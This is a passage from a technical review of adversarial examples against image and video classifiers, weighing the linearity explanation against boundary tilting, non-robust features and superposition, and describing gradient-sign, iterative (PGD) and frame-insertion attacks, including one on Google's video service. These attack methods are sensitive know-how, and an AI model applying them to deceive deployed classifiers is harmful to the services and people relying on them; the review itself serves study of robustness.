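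In a related experiment, the team fed each model 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever the model gave any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of the images and softmax regression on 59.8%, while the RBF network never did. This fits the idea that linear parts give extreme outputs far from the training data. However, shallow RBF networks generalise poorly. The team also built deeper models with enough of this kind of nonlinearity to resist attack, but could not train them to a low error even on the training set. They suggest a trade-off between how easy a model is to train and how well it resists attack.

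Goodfellow and colleagues count the success of such a simple attack as evidence for their explanation. This evidence is fairly indirect, because the attack requires only that the loss rise along the chosen direction, and the loss can rise without doing so linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found more nonlinearity along gradient-sign directions than along random ones, which is one of several objections to the explanation.

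### Why an example made for one network fools another

When an altered image transfers, a second network also gets it wrong, and often gives it the same wrong label as the first. The 2013 idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets does not easily explain either fact, since we would not expect two separately trained networks to have pockets in the same places.

On the linear view, adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than tiny pockets. A perturbation raises the loss whenever its dot product with the gradient is positive, which is true of half of all directions, though most of them raise it only slightly. An attacker who picks a reasonably good direction and goes far enough will cross the decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on a maxout network by moving an image of a 4 along its gradient-sign direction. The scores of the ten classes changed in nearly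 straight segments, and once the label was wrong it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. They concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches.

If so, a perturbation computed for one image should often work on others. In a linear model this is certain, because w·η does not depend on the image. For deep networks, the paper's claim rests on the breadth of the regions, and it reports no test that applies one image's perturbation to other images. The gradient at the clean image is an incomplete guide to which directions work. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found adversarial perturbations whose dot product with that gradient was negative, and larger perturbations matched the gradient less closely.

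In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017) measured how broad the adversarial regions are by counting how many directions at right angles to one another all fool a network. If the loss is linear and the attacker needs only a fraction α of the rise in loss that the gradient direction would give, the number is 1/α², rounded down and capped at the number of input dimensions. An attacker who needs a fifth of the rise therefore has up to 25 such directions. On fully connected MNIST networks, with an L2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44 directions per image, of which about 25 also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. On convolutional networks, they found only about 15 directions per image, of which two transferred.

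The same study measured the distance between different models' borders. Along an adversarial direction, the first network's border was 1.64 from the image on average, and another undefended network's border was 0.32 from the first network's. A gap this small is consistent with the 2013 experiments, in which transfer jumped when the experimenters enlarged their perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that transfer isn't inevitable, by building a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

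Explaining the second fact, that networks agree on the wrong label, requires a further assumption. Goodfellow and colleagues propose that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Because learning generalises, that classifier's weights are similar when it is trained on different subsets of the data, so networks trained on different subsets would have similar weaknesses.

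To test this, they made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. Of the digits that fooled maxout, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as maxout for 54.6%, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. Much of that gap arises because the two models have different error rates. When each model was compared with maxout only on digits that both got wrong, the softmax classifier matched maxout's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. The softmax classifier, which is linear, therefore predicted the deep network's mistakes better than the RBF network did, as expected under the hypothesis.

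The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to interpret. With nine wrong digits to choose from, random guessing would give about 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the RBF network also agrees with softmax 53.6% of the time, and they take this as a sign that its behaviour has a strong linear component. But the agreement may also arise because some digits look alike, so that any classifier that misreads a 4 is likely to call it a 9. The experiment has no control that separates the two explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all of those that transfer, and claim only that linear behaviour is a major cause.

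The linear explanation fits the results on ImageNet less well. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the input gradients of five large networks on 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. The networks' gradients were almost at right angles to one another, which would be unexpected if the networks shared one underlying set of linear weights. In one example, as they moved a photograph along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's answer switched between wrong and right more than once before it stayed wrong, a much less regular pattern than the single wide region in the MNIST trace.

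Adversarial examples still transferred between networks. When an optimiser changed the photographs by about 23 brightness levels root-mean-square, accuracy on the networks it had not used fell to between 5% and 39%, while random noise of the same size left it between 67% and 86%. With changes of one or two levels, those networks still labelled at least 84% of the photographs correctly. When two networks were both wrong about an example made for VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in roughly 13% to 40% of cases, out of 999 possible wrong labels. In the example that Liu and colleagues plotted, the borders of all five networks nearly coincided on a plane through the photograph. The networks therefore had similar borders but different gradients, so only part of the 2014 account holds.

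A more direct test is to make a network more linear and see whether its adversarial examples transfer better. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, removed the rectified linear units from the last two blocks of a CIFAR-10 network and briefly retrained it. With the best amount of retraining, the modified network's examples fooled three other networks 90% to 93% of the time, compared with 62% to 65% for the original network's. Longer retraining reduced the gain. Leaving the network intact and ignoring those units only during backpropagation worked nearly as well. Guo, Li and Chen describe the hypothesis as "partially verified", because as more units are removed, the network eventually loses its accuracy and its gradients stop resembling those of its targets.

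### Repeating the step

If a network were perfectly linear, one gradient-sign step would be the best possible attack within its budget. In a real network the gradient changes as the image moves, and a direction that raised the loss at the start may no longer do so by the end. The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method:

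x₀ = x, and x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Here α is the step size, ∇L(x_t, y) is the input gradient at the current image, and "clip" pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the range from 0 to 255. They used steps of one brightness level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That makes five steps for a budget of four levels and twenty for a budget of sixteen, slightly more than the number needed to reach the edge of the budget.

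On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the one-step attack roughly halved the accuracy of the network Inception v3 with the smallest budget, two levels. Raising the budget to as much as 32 levels hardly lowered accuracy further, although in a linear model a longer step always does more damage. The iterative attack was more effective at every budget below 48 levels. In random samples of 102 photographs with a budget of four levels, accuracy was 33.3% under the one-step attack and 12.7% under the iterative one. However, the iterative attack's finer perturbations were more fragile. When Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed copies of the altered images, more of the one-step examples than the iterative ones still fooled the network.

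A similar trade-off can appear when examples made on one model are used against another. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked the ImageNet network ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. One step fooled it on 49.2% of images and ten smaller steps on 99.6%, which gives some idea of how far the network is from linear over that distance. But the ten-step examples fooled VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time, against 54.6% for the one-step examples, and they also did worse on every other undefended network they were transferred to. Repeated steps probably fit the perturbation to details of one network that others do not share. Averaging the gradient over successive steps, a technique called momentum, raised the rate on VGG-16 to 57.9%. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Guo and colleagues, however, the iterative examples transferred better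 than the one-step ones.

Mądry and colleagues gave the iterative attack the form and name that most papers now use, projected gradient descent (PGD). They treated it as a general method for finding the highest loss within the budget, and started each run from a random point inside the budget instead of from the clean image. The search is not guaranteed to find the highest loss, but when they ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would do much better. On a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack, accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty, so testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robustness.

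This attack is still the usual test of robustness, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark for defences. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses typical current settings: twenty steps, each a quarter of the budget, from a random start, with three restarts per image. The attack succeeds on an image if any run fools the model. A fixed step size is seldom the best, so some testers prefer a variant called APGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs (*SDM*, 2026).

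## Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

The debate over the linear explanation mixes three questions: why almost every image has an adversarial example close by, why one gradient step is enough to find it, and why it often fools other networks too. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* answers all three with linearity. Most critics attack its account of why the examples exist. Its account of why one step finds them is stronger and is now supported by theorems, though mainly for networks with random weights.

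### Is linear behaviour enough?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy claimed that linear behaviour is enough to give a model adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the attacker's shift, w·η, has to be compared with the score it must overcome, w·x. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the number of inputs grows, the shift and the score both grow, and the ratio between them stays the same.

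They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then enlarged to 200 by 200, 51 times as many pixels. A linear support vector machine misclassified 2.7% of the digits at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99%, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small digits and 31 on the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.164 on the small digits and 0.155 on the large ones, so the extra pixels hardly helped the attacker.

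Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. The smallest change that brings an image to the classifier's boundary turns the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would also call that image halfway between the classes. Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is artificial, but one counterexample refutes the claim that linearity and many inputs are enough to produce adversarial examples.

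Their third complaint is about the evidence from logistic regression on MNIST. The model's weights look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, and the perturbations that fool it are plainly visible. But a faint, noise-like pattern was enough to fool GoogLeNet on the panda image, so the logistic regression model's weakness does little to explain GoogLeNet's.

### Image size and the scale of the weights

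The original argument keeps the average weight fixed while the number of inputs grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that real networks do not work this way. Engineers draw a unit's starting weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals keep about the same size from layer to layer. With d inputs, a typical weight has a size of about 1/√d, and the attacker's total shift becomes

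ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d

Four times as many pixels therefore double the shift instead of quadrupling it.

This is compatible with Tanay and Griffin's result. As an image gets larger, the attacker's shift grows. If the weights are random, the terms of w·x mostly cancel, so the score stays about the same size. If the weights have learned the shape of a digit, the terms add up and the score grows along with the shift. So whether a larger image is easier to attack depends on how well the weights match the differences between the classes.

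Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root rule for a wide range of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), including convolutional ones, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof assumes that the weights average zero, that their variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, and that they are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a unit. It also assumes that half of the ReLUs are off, independently of the weights. These assumptions hold, at least approximately, before training but not afterwards. The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which include transformers.

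They therefore ran experiments on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks on each size. The summed size of the input gradient, Σ|g_i|, still grew with √d, or about eightfold from the smallest images to the largest. Vulnerability also grew, while accuracy on clean images did not depend on size. Stronger adversarial training weakened the effect and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about that point. Tanay and Griffin's classifier was also regularised (its training penalised large weights), which may be another reason it showed no effect of size.

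### Boundaries that run close to the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that images fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. A boundary can separate the classes well within that part and still lie very close to it. The training data barely constrain the boundary's angle in directions where the images hardly vary, so the boundary can tilt in those directions without changing many labels.

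Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. The classifier's boundary starts 9° from perpendicular to the first direction, then tilts along the second until it is 81° from perpendicular. By Tanay and Griffin's formula, only 0.2% of the images change their label. But for an image one unit along the first direction, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. The tilt therefore barely changes accuracy on a test set, but an attacker needs a perturbation only a sixth as large to change that image's label.

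Overfitting can cause such a tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise, the weight vector of a regularised classifier stayed within about 3° of the line between the two class averages. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every noise image in the training set, and its weight vector tilted about 87° from that line. Its adversarial examples were then as faint and noise-like as GoogLeNet's, although the classifier was still linear.

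Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of this tilt, but they tested only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. Ordinary regularisation does not reliably fix the problem. After Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, a regularised classifier misread only 1.5% of test digits, yet changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ could alter its answer.

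### Useful features that a small change can flip

Overfitting would make adversarial examples a kind of mistake that better training might remove. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks rely on faint patterns because those patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

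E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

A small example, based on their mathematical model, shows why a network would use one. Suppose there are two independent measurements with normal distributions. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first measurement alone gives 84% accuracy and the second gives 98%. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 40. A typical image scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and lowering the second measurement by 0.125 brings that score to zero. A classifier that used only the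 first measurement would withstand a change eight times as large, but it would get 16% of images wrong. The boundary is tilted along a direction of low variance, as Tanay and Griffin describe, and the tilt makes the classifier more accurate.

To show that networks use such features on real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on labels that look wrong. They picked a target class for each training image and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it the target label. They then relabelled the image with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled a cat. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on the original test set. In one version, they chose the target at random for every image. In the other, the target depended on the true class, so all dogs might be labelled cats.

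| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets fixed by true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the perturbations were only quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing that helps with clean photographs. In the random version, the perturbations may carry traces of the target class's robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite a calculation by Gabriel Goh that this leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy. Leakage is less of a concern in the fixed version, where the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that had learned to call every dog a cat would fail on clean images, but this one scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

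The team also ran the reverse experiment, building training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with some robustness. This is hard to reconcile with the view that linear behaviour alone makes networks fragile, because only the data changed, not the architecture or training method.

Non-robust features do not account for every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues do not claim they do. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn to classify clean images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. It also repeats the relabelling experiment and confirms that networks can learn from non-robust features, so both kinds of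 adversarial example seem to exist.

### Features that share directions

Another proposal is that adversarial examples arise from how a network stores its features. A layer with 100 units can have at most 100 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than 100 features, some of their directions must partly overlap, which researchers call superposition. Changing one feature then slightly changes the values the network computes for others.

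Suppose the network reads the feature "cat" along one direction, and 50 other features have directions that overlap with it by 0.1 each. An attacker who raises each of those features by 0.2 raises the "cat" reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, without adding anything that looks like a cat. The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, except that the small contributions come from many pixels instead of many features.

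Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition is linked to adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested this with three experiments on toy models and the image network ResNet18, and concluded that superposition is "at least one causal factor". *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable in synthetic settings where the experimenters controlled how much superposition there was. The evidence from realistic networks is weaker than the evidence from the relabelling experiment. The two accounts are compatible, because a network could store both robust and non-robust features in overlapping directions.

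### Why one gradient step is enough

A useful but fragile feature, or a tilted boundary that is also strongly curved, might in principle be hard for an attacker to find. The gradient at the clean image is a good guide only if the slope stays roughly the same as the attacker changes the image.

Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur tested the assumption behind the linear explanation in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is exactly linear within any region of the input space where no unit switches on or off. Their algorithm finds every point where a line crosses from one such region to the next. It found many regions between test images and their gradient-sign adversarial examples. In one set of ordinarily trained networks, the gradient-sign line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction, and the middle half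 of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the assumption is false.

Crossing many regions need not change the slope much, because neighbouring regions can have nearly the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients further along the line. The average difference was more than 250%, so the slope did change considerably.

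Even that does not mean the step fails, because a gradient can change a great deal while keeping its component along the attacker's path. If it goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5), it has changed by 250% of its original length, but a step along the first axis still raises the loss at the original rate. The 250% change is good evidence against a close linear fit, but weaker evidence about whether the loss keeps rising in the direction of the step.

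The linear picture seems to hold well for very small changes and get worse as they grow. At a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over one brightness level, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the input gradient predicted almost exactly how vulnerable a network was to the iterative attack, whichever of several training methods they had used. When Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 levels, an attack with a single step did much worse than one with ten.

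Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that a path of the same length crosses up to five times fewer linear regions in networks trained to resist attack. This is compatible with the linearity explanation, even though it seems to make the more resistant networks more linear. The predicted damage, ε Σ|g_i|, depends on how steep the function is, and a linear function can be nearly flat, so "too steep" would have described the problem better than "too linear".

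For networks with random weights, mathematicians have proved that one step works. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_j ψ(w_j · x)

where k is the number of hidden units, ψ is the function each unit applies, the entries of each w_j are random with variance 1/d, and each a_j is +1 or −1 at random. The sign of f(x) is the label. The proof compares three sizes for an input of length √d:

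- The output f(x) is typically of the order of 1, and so is the length of its gradient.
- If the function were linear, a step of length about 1 against the output's sign would therefore be enough to flip it.
- The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so the function is close enough to linear for the step to work.

The step is thus smaller than the input by a factor of about √d, up to a constant multiple. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388.

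ReLUs complicate the last part of the proof because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches. Bubeck and colleagues show that only a small share of the units switch during the step, at most about 1.3% for 150,528 inputs and a fixed step of length 1. A network with a million hidden units could cross thousands of region boundaries while almost 99% of its units did not switch, so in this setting the slope can stay nearly constant across many regions. They also note that, for ReLUs, the fixed direction Σ a_j w_j would work in place of the gradient for nearly any input, which supports the 2014 claim that direction matters more than position.

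The theorem for ReLUs requires more hidden units than inputs, but not exponentially more. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed many more kinds of unit. They only had to show that the function is nearly linear along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. Their results also cover networks with several layers, as do those of Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. Bartlett and colleagues add that depth has to be limited in some way, because a sufficiently deep random network computes almost the same output for every input, so an attacker cannot flip its classification.

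A random network has learned nothing from data, so the theorems also show that a model can be this sensitive without any non-robust features. It is less clear whether they describe trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour, and the 250% change in slope suggests that it often does not. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that some trained two-layer ReLU networks are also fragile, but it covers only training sets of at most about √d examples, which is about 388 for 224 by 224 colour images.

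Montanari and Wu contrast their result with an argument from geometry. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and each class takes up a fixed share of it, almost every input lies near a boundary. This would explain why adversarial examples are common, but not why they are so easy to find. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues doubt that the argument applies to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and real images are far from evenly spread.

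### Why examples transfer

The theorems about random networks apply to one network at a time, and near-linearity alone does not explain why two networks would share a weakness. The 2014 assumption that all networks resemble the same linear classifier would explain it, but Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular, which is evidence against that assumption.

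Non-robust features explain transfer more directly. They belong to the data, so networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that flips such a feature will affect every network that uses it. Two networks could share these features and still have very different gradients if much of each gradient came from quirks specific to that network, though nobody in this debate has shown that this happens.

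Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with five architectures. They trained each on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, using the version with fixed targets, and measured its accuracy on clean images. An architecture that does well on this test must be good at learning the features that the ResNet-50 uses. After ordinary training, the architectures that had scored higher were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five is a small sample, though, and some architectures may simply learn better in general. The superposition account predicts transfer for a similar reason, because models trained on similar data develop similar patterns of overlap between features, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

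Nakkiran designed his adversarial examples not to transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them did not become a good classifier. This is what one would expect if transfer depends on features that networks share.

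## Applying the gradient-sign step to a whole clip

A clip holds far more numbers than a photograph, but the gradient-sign formula works on an array of any size. For a clip x with label y and loss L, the step is still

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Lo uses the same formula for images and videos, with a separate definition of x for each. One pass of backpropagation gives a gradient for every pixel value in every frame, and the step moves each value by ε.

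How the gradient reaches a frame depends on how the model combines frames. If the model scores each frame separately and averages the scores, the gradient reaches a frame only through that frame's own score. With three-dimensional filters, a pixel contributes to first-layer outputs at several time steps, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients through all of those outputs. In a recurrent network, an early frame also affects later predictions through the internal state, and backpropagation includes those effects in the frame's gradient. In a video transformer, the gradient passes through the attention between patches in different frames. The software used to train the model computes these gradients automatically, so the attacker does not have to derive them by hand.

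### Whether more frames help the attacker

In the earlier linear example, every weight had a size of 0.001, and a budget of four brightness levels let the attacker lower the score of an image by 2.36, just enough to change its label from a starting score of 2.20. Now suppose the model applies the same weights to each of 32 frames, for a total of 4,816,896 inputs. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the video is motionless, so every frame scores 2.20.

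| How the model combines frames | Frames changed | Score before | Shift | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the scores | 32 | 70.4 | 75.6 | −5.2 |
| Averages the scores | 32 | 2.20 | 2.36 | −0.16 |
| Averages the scores | 1 | 2.20 | 0.07 | 2.13 |

The sum of the scores is 32 times their average, so a model that adds them makes both the shift and the score that the attacker has to overcome 32 times larger. The two models therefore give the same label to every video, attacked or not, and differ only in confidence. After the attack, the averaging model still gives the right class a probability of 0.46, while the adding model gives it less than 0.01. The perturbation is also the same for both models, since dividing a gradient by 32 does not change its sign.

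Changing a single frame here lowers the average by only 0.07 and the probability of the right class from 0.90 to 0.89. To change the label, the attacker would have to alter at least 30 of the 32 frames.

In real networks, the size of the weights changes as inputs are added. By the square-root rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 32 times as many inputs would make the shift grow by √32, or about 5.7, from 2.36 to 13.4. This helps the attacker if the weights for different frames are unrelated, because the score then stays about the same size. If the weights follow the same pattern in every frame of a motionless video, the score also grows 5.7-fold and the attacker gains nothing. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean, makes gradients smaller than the square-root rule predicts. However, their experiments used enlarged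 photographs, not longer clips.

I3D starts out close to the averaging case, because before any training on video it responds to a repeated still image just as the image network behind it does. At that stage, an attacker who repeats an adversarial photograph for the length of a clip gets the same wrong answer from both networks, with the same perturbation budget per pixel. Training on video can make I3D more or less vulnerable to this attack.

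Having more inputs therefore does not by itself make a video model more fragile. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives video's higher dimension as a reason why video models are more susceptible than image models, but this explanation is too simple. Lo makes the safer claim that the extra dimension allows more kinds of adversarial video. A proper test would be to train the same network on clips of different lengths and attack each version with the same limit on the change to each pixel.

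### Game screens and spliced-in pictures

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the first gradient-sign attacks on a stack of frames. The targets were networks that had learned to play four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. Each network took in the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers, and rated the possible moves.

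A moment in a game has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues used the network's top-ranked move as the label and raised the loss for it. Some of the networks were deep Q-networks, which always play the move with the highest rating. A tiny change to the screen usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere. To get a useful gradient, the researchers turned the ratings into probabilities with a softmax, but only while computing the attack.

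With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.001, the attack often cut the score by half or more. This ε is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered screens in that format would erase the perturbation. The attacker therefore has to change the pixel values after the program has read the screen. Each screen also appears in several successive stacks, and if the attacker computes a new step for every stack, the same screen can carry a different perturbation each time. This would not work for an edited video file, which has only one version of each frame.

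In the same year, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) fooled a commercial video service without using gradients. In *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, they took three of Google's own sample videos and inserted a picture every two seconds, which is one frame in 50 at 25 frames per second. When they inserted a picture of a car into a video about animals, the service's top label was "Audi", at 98% confidence. A plate of food produced "Pasta", at 99%. For all three videos and all four pictures they tried, the service returned only labels that fitted the inserted picture.

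*Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by the same group, explained why so few frames were enough. Their tests indicated that the service analysed only the first frame of each second. Inserting a picture at that position every second therefore replaced every frame the service analysed, although the picture took up only 4% of the video. Inserting it every two seconds replaced half of those frames. As a defence, they suggested sampling frames at random.

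The inserted pictures are not small perturbations under either norm, since each one changes a whole frame. People miss them because each is on screen for only a twenty-fifth of a second. The attack also shows that counting frames in a file can mislead. A model that averages 32 frames weights each by 1/32, but a service that skips most of the film gives some frames far more weight and ignores others.

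### Following the gradient through optical flow

Inkawhich and colleagues applied the gradient-sign step to action recognition in 2018. In a two-stream model, they attacked the motion stream, which takes optical flow as input instead of pixels. A gradient-sign step on the flow fields would not be enough, because the attacker needs altered frames, and there may be no frames that produce the altered flow.

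Their model took 11 consecutive frames, and FlowNet2 estimated the 10 flow fields between them. A ResNet-152, a deep image network adapted to take flow, then chose one of UCF101's 101 actions. Let x_n be frame n and F_n the flow from frame n to frame n + 1. The chain rule carries the gradient of the loss back through FlowNet2 to the frame:

∂L/∂x_n = (∂L/∂F_(n−1)) · (∂F_(n−1)/∂x_n) + (∂L/∂F_n) · (∂F_n/∂x_n)

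In each product, the first factor comes from the classifier and measures how the loss changes with the flow. The second comes from FlowNet2 and measures how the flow changes with the frame. The first and last frames have only one product each.

Inkawhich and colleagues used this gradient in three attacks:

- The one-shot attack is the ordinary gradient-sign step. It computes the gradient once and changes all 11 frames by ε.
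- The frame-by-frame attack also computes the gradient once, but ranks the frames by the average size of their gradients. It changes the top frame by ε, checks the label, and goes on to the next frame only if the model is still right.
- The refreshed attack works in the same way, except that it computes the gradient and the ranking again after every failed attempt. It never changes the same frame twice.

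In one example with ε = 0.025, the model labelled the original clip "Rowing" with 99.8% confidence. The one-shot attack changed the label to "BreastStroke" at 97.9%. The frame-by-frame attack produced the same wrong label by changing three frames, and the refreshed attack produced "FrontCrawl" by changing two.

The table shows accuracy on single clips and the average number of frames changed in successful attacks. Without an attack, accuracy was 74.01%. The values of ε presumably apply to pixels scaled from 0 to 1, so they correspond to about 1.3 to 9 brightness levels.

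| ε | One-shot: accuracy | Frame-by-frame: accuracy | Frames changed | Refreshed: accuracy | Frames changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 25.74% | 25.25% | 2.44 | 3.80% | 2.94 |
| 0.015 | 23.63% | 22.08% | 2.23 | 0.78% | 2.37 |
| 0.025 | 17.83% | 15.79% | 2.55 | 0.21% | 2.15 |
| 0.035 | 12.90% | 11.08% | 2.75 | 0.08% | 2.07 |

The attacks also worked on whole videos, which the model labels by averaging its predictions over non-overlapping clips. At ε = 0.005, the one-shot attack lowered accuracy from 80.96% to 29.44%, and the refreshed attack lowered it to 3.91%.

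Inkawhich and colleagues argue that fooling the motion network compromises the whole two-stream model, because the motion network alone is more accurate than the image network alone. They did not attack both networks together. The image network's correct prediction might still outweigh the motion network's wrong one, and an attacker would need one perturbation that works on both.

### What the refreshed gradient reveals

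At ε = 0.005, the one-shot attack fooled the model on about 65% of the clips it had labelled correctly, while the refreshed attack fooled it on about 95%. The loss is therefore not linear in the pixels. If it were, the gradient would be the same after every change, so refreshing it would make no difference. The one-shot attack would also be the strongest possible at a given ε, so no perturbation of two or three frames could beat it.

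The refreshed attack also checks the label after each frame and can stop as soon as it succeeds. The plain frame-by-frame attack can do the same, and if it never succeeds early, it ends with exactly the one-shot perturbation. At ε = 0.005 it leaves accuracy only half a percentage point lower than the one-shot attack does, so almost all of the gap between the refreshed and one-shot attacks must come from recomputing the gradient. Changing one frame by little more than one brightness level can evidently alter the gradient enough to make the original directions for the other frames unreliable.

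The first gradient is still useful, since a single step fools the model on about two-thirds of the clips it had classified correctly. Multiplying ε by seven, from 0.005 to 0.035, lowers one-shot accuracy only from 25.74% to 12.90%. Kurakin and colleagues found a similar flattening on photographs. Nearly all the clips lie close to a decision boundary that the one-shot step often misses, since the refreshed attack of Inkawhich and colleagues leaves only 3.80% accuracy at the smallest budget. This result counts against their own explanation for the flattening, which is that many clips lie close to a boundary and most of the rest lie far from one.

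The experiment cannot show whether most of this curvature comes from FlowNet2 or from the classifier behind it, but single frames matter much more here than in the linear example. Averaged over all budgets, more than 40% of the refreshed attack's successes and nearly 60% of the plain frame-by-frame attack's needed only one changed frame. Changing one frame affects two of the ten flow fields, and a flow algorithm may register noise that appears in only one frame as movement. Inkawhich and colleagues give a similar explanation for why frame-by-frame changes worked slightly better than the one-shot attack.

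### Weaker effects on other flow algorithms

Many action-recognition systems use older flow algorithms, such as TV-L1 and Farneback, instead of FlowNet2. Inkawhich and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-152 on the output of each algorithm and tested both networks against perturbations made with the FlowNet2 system.

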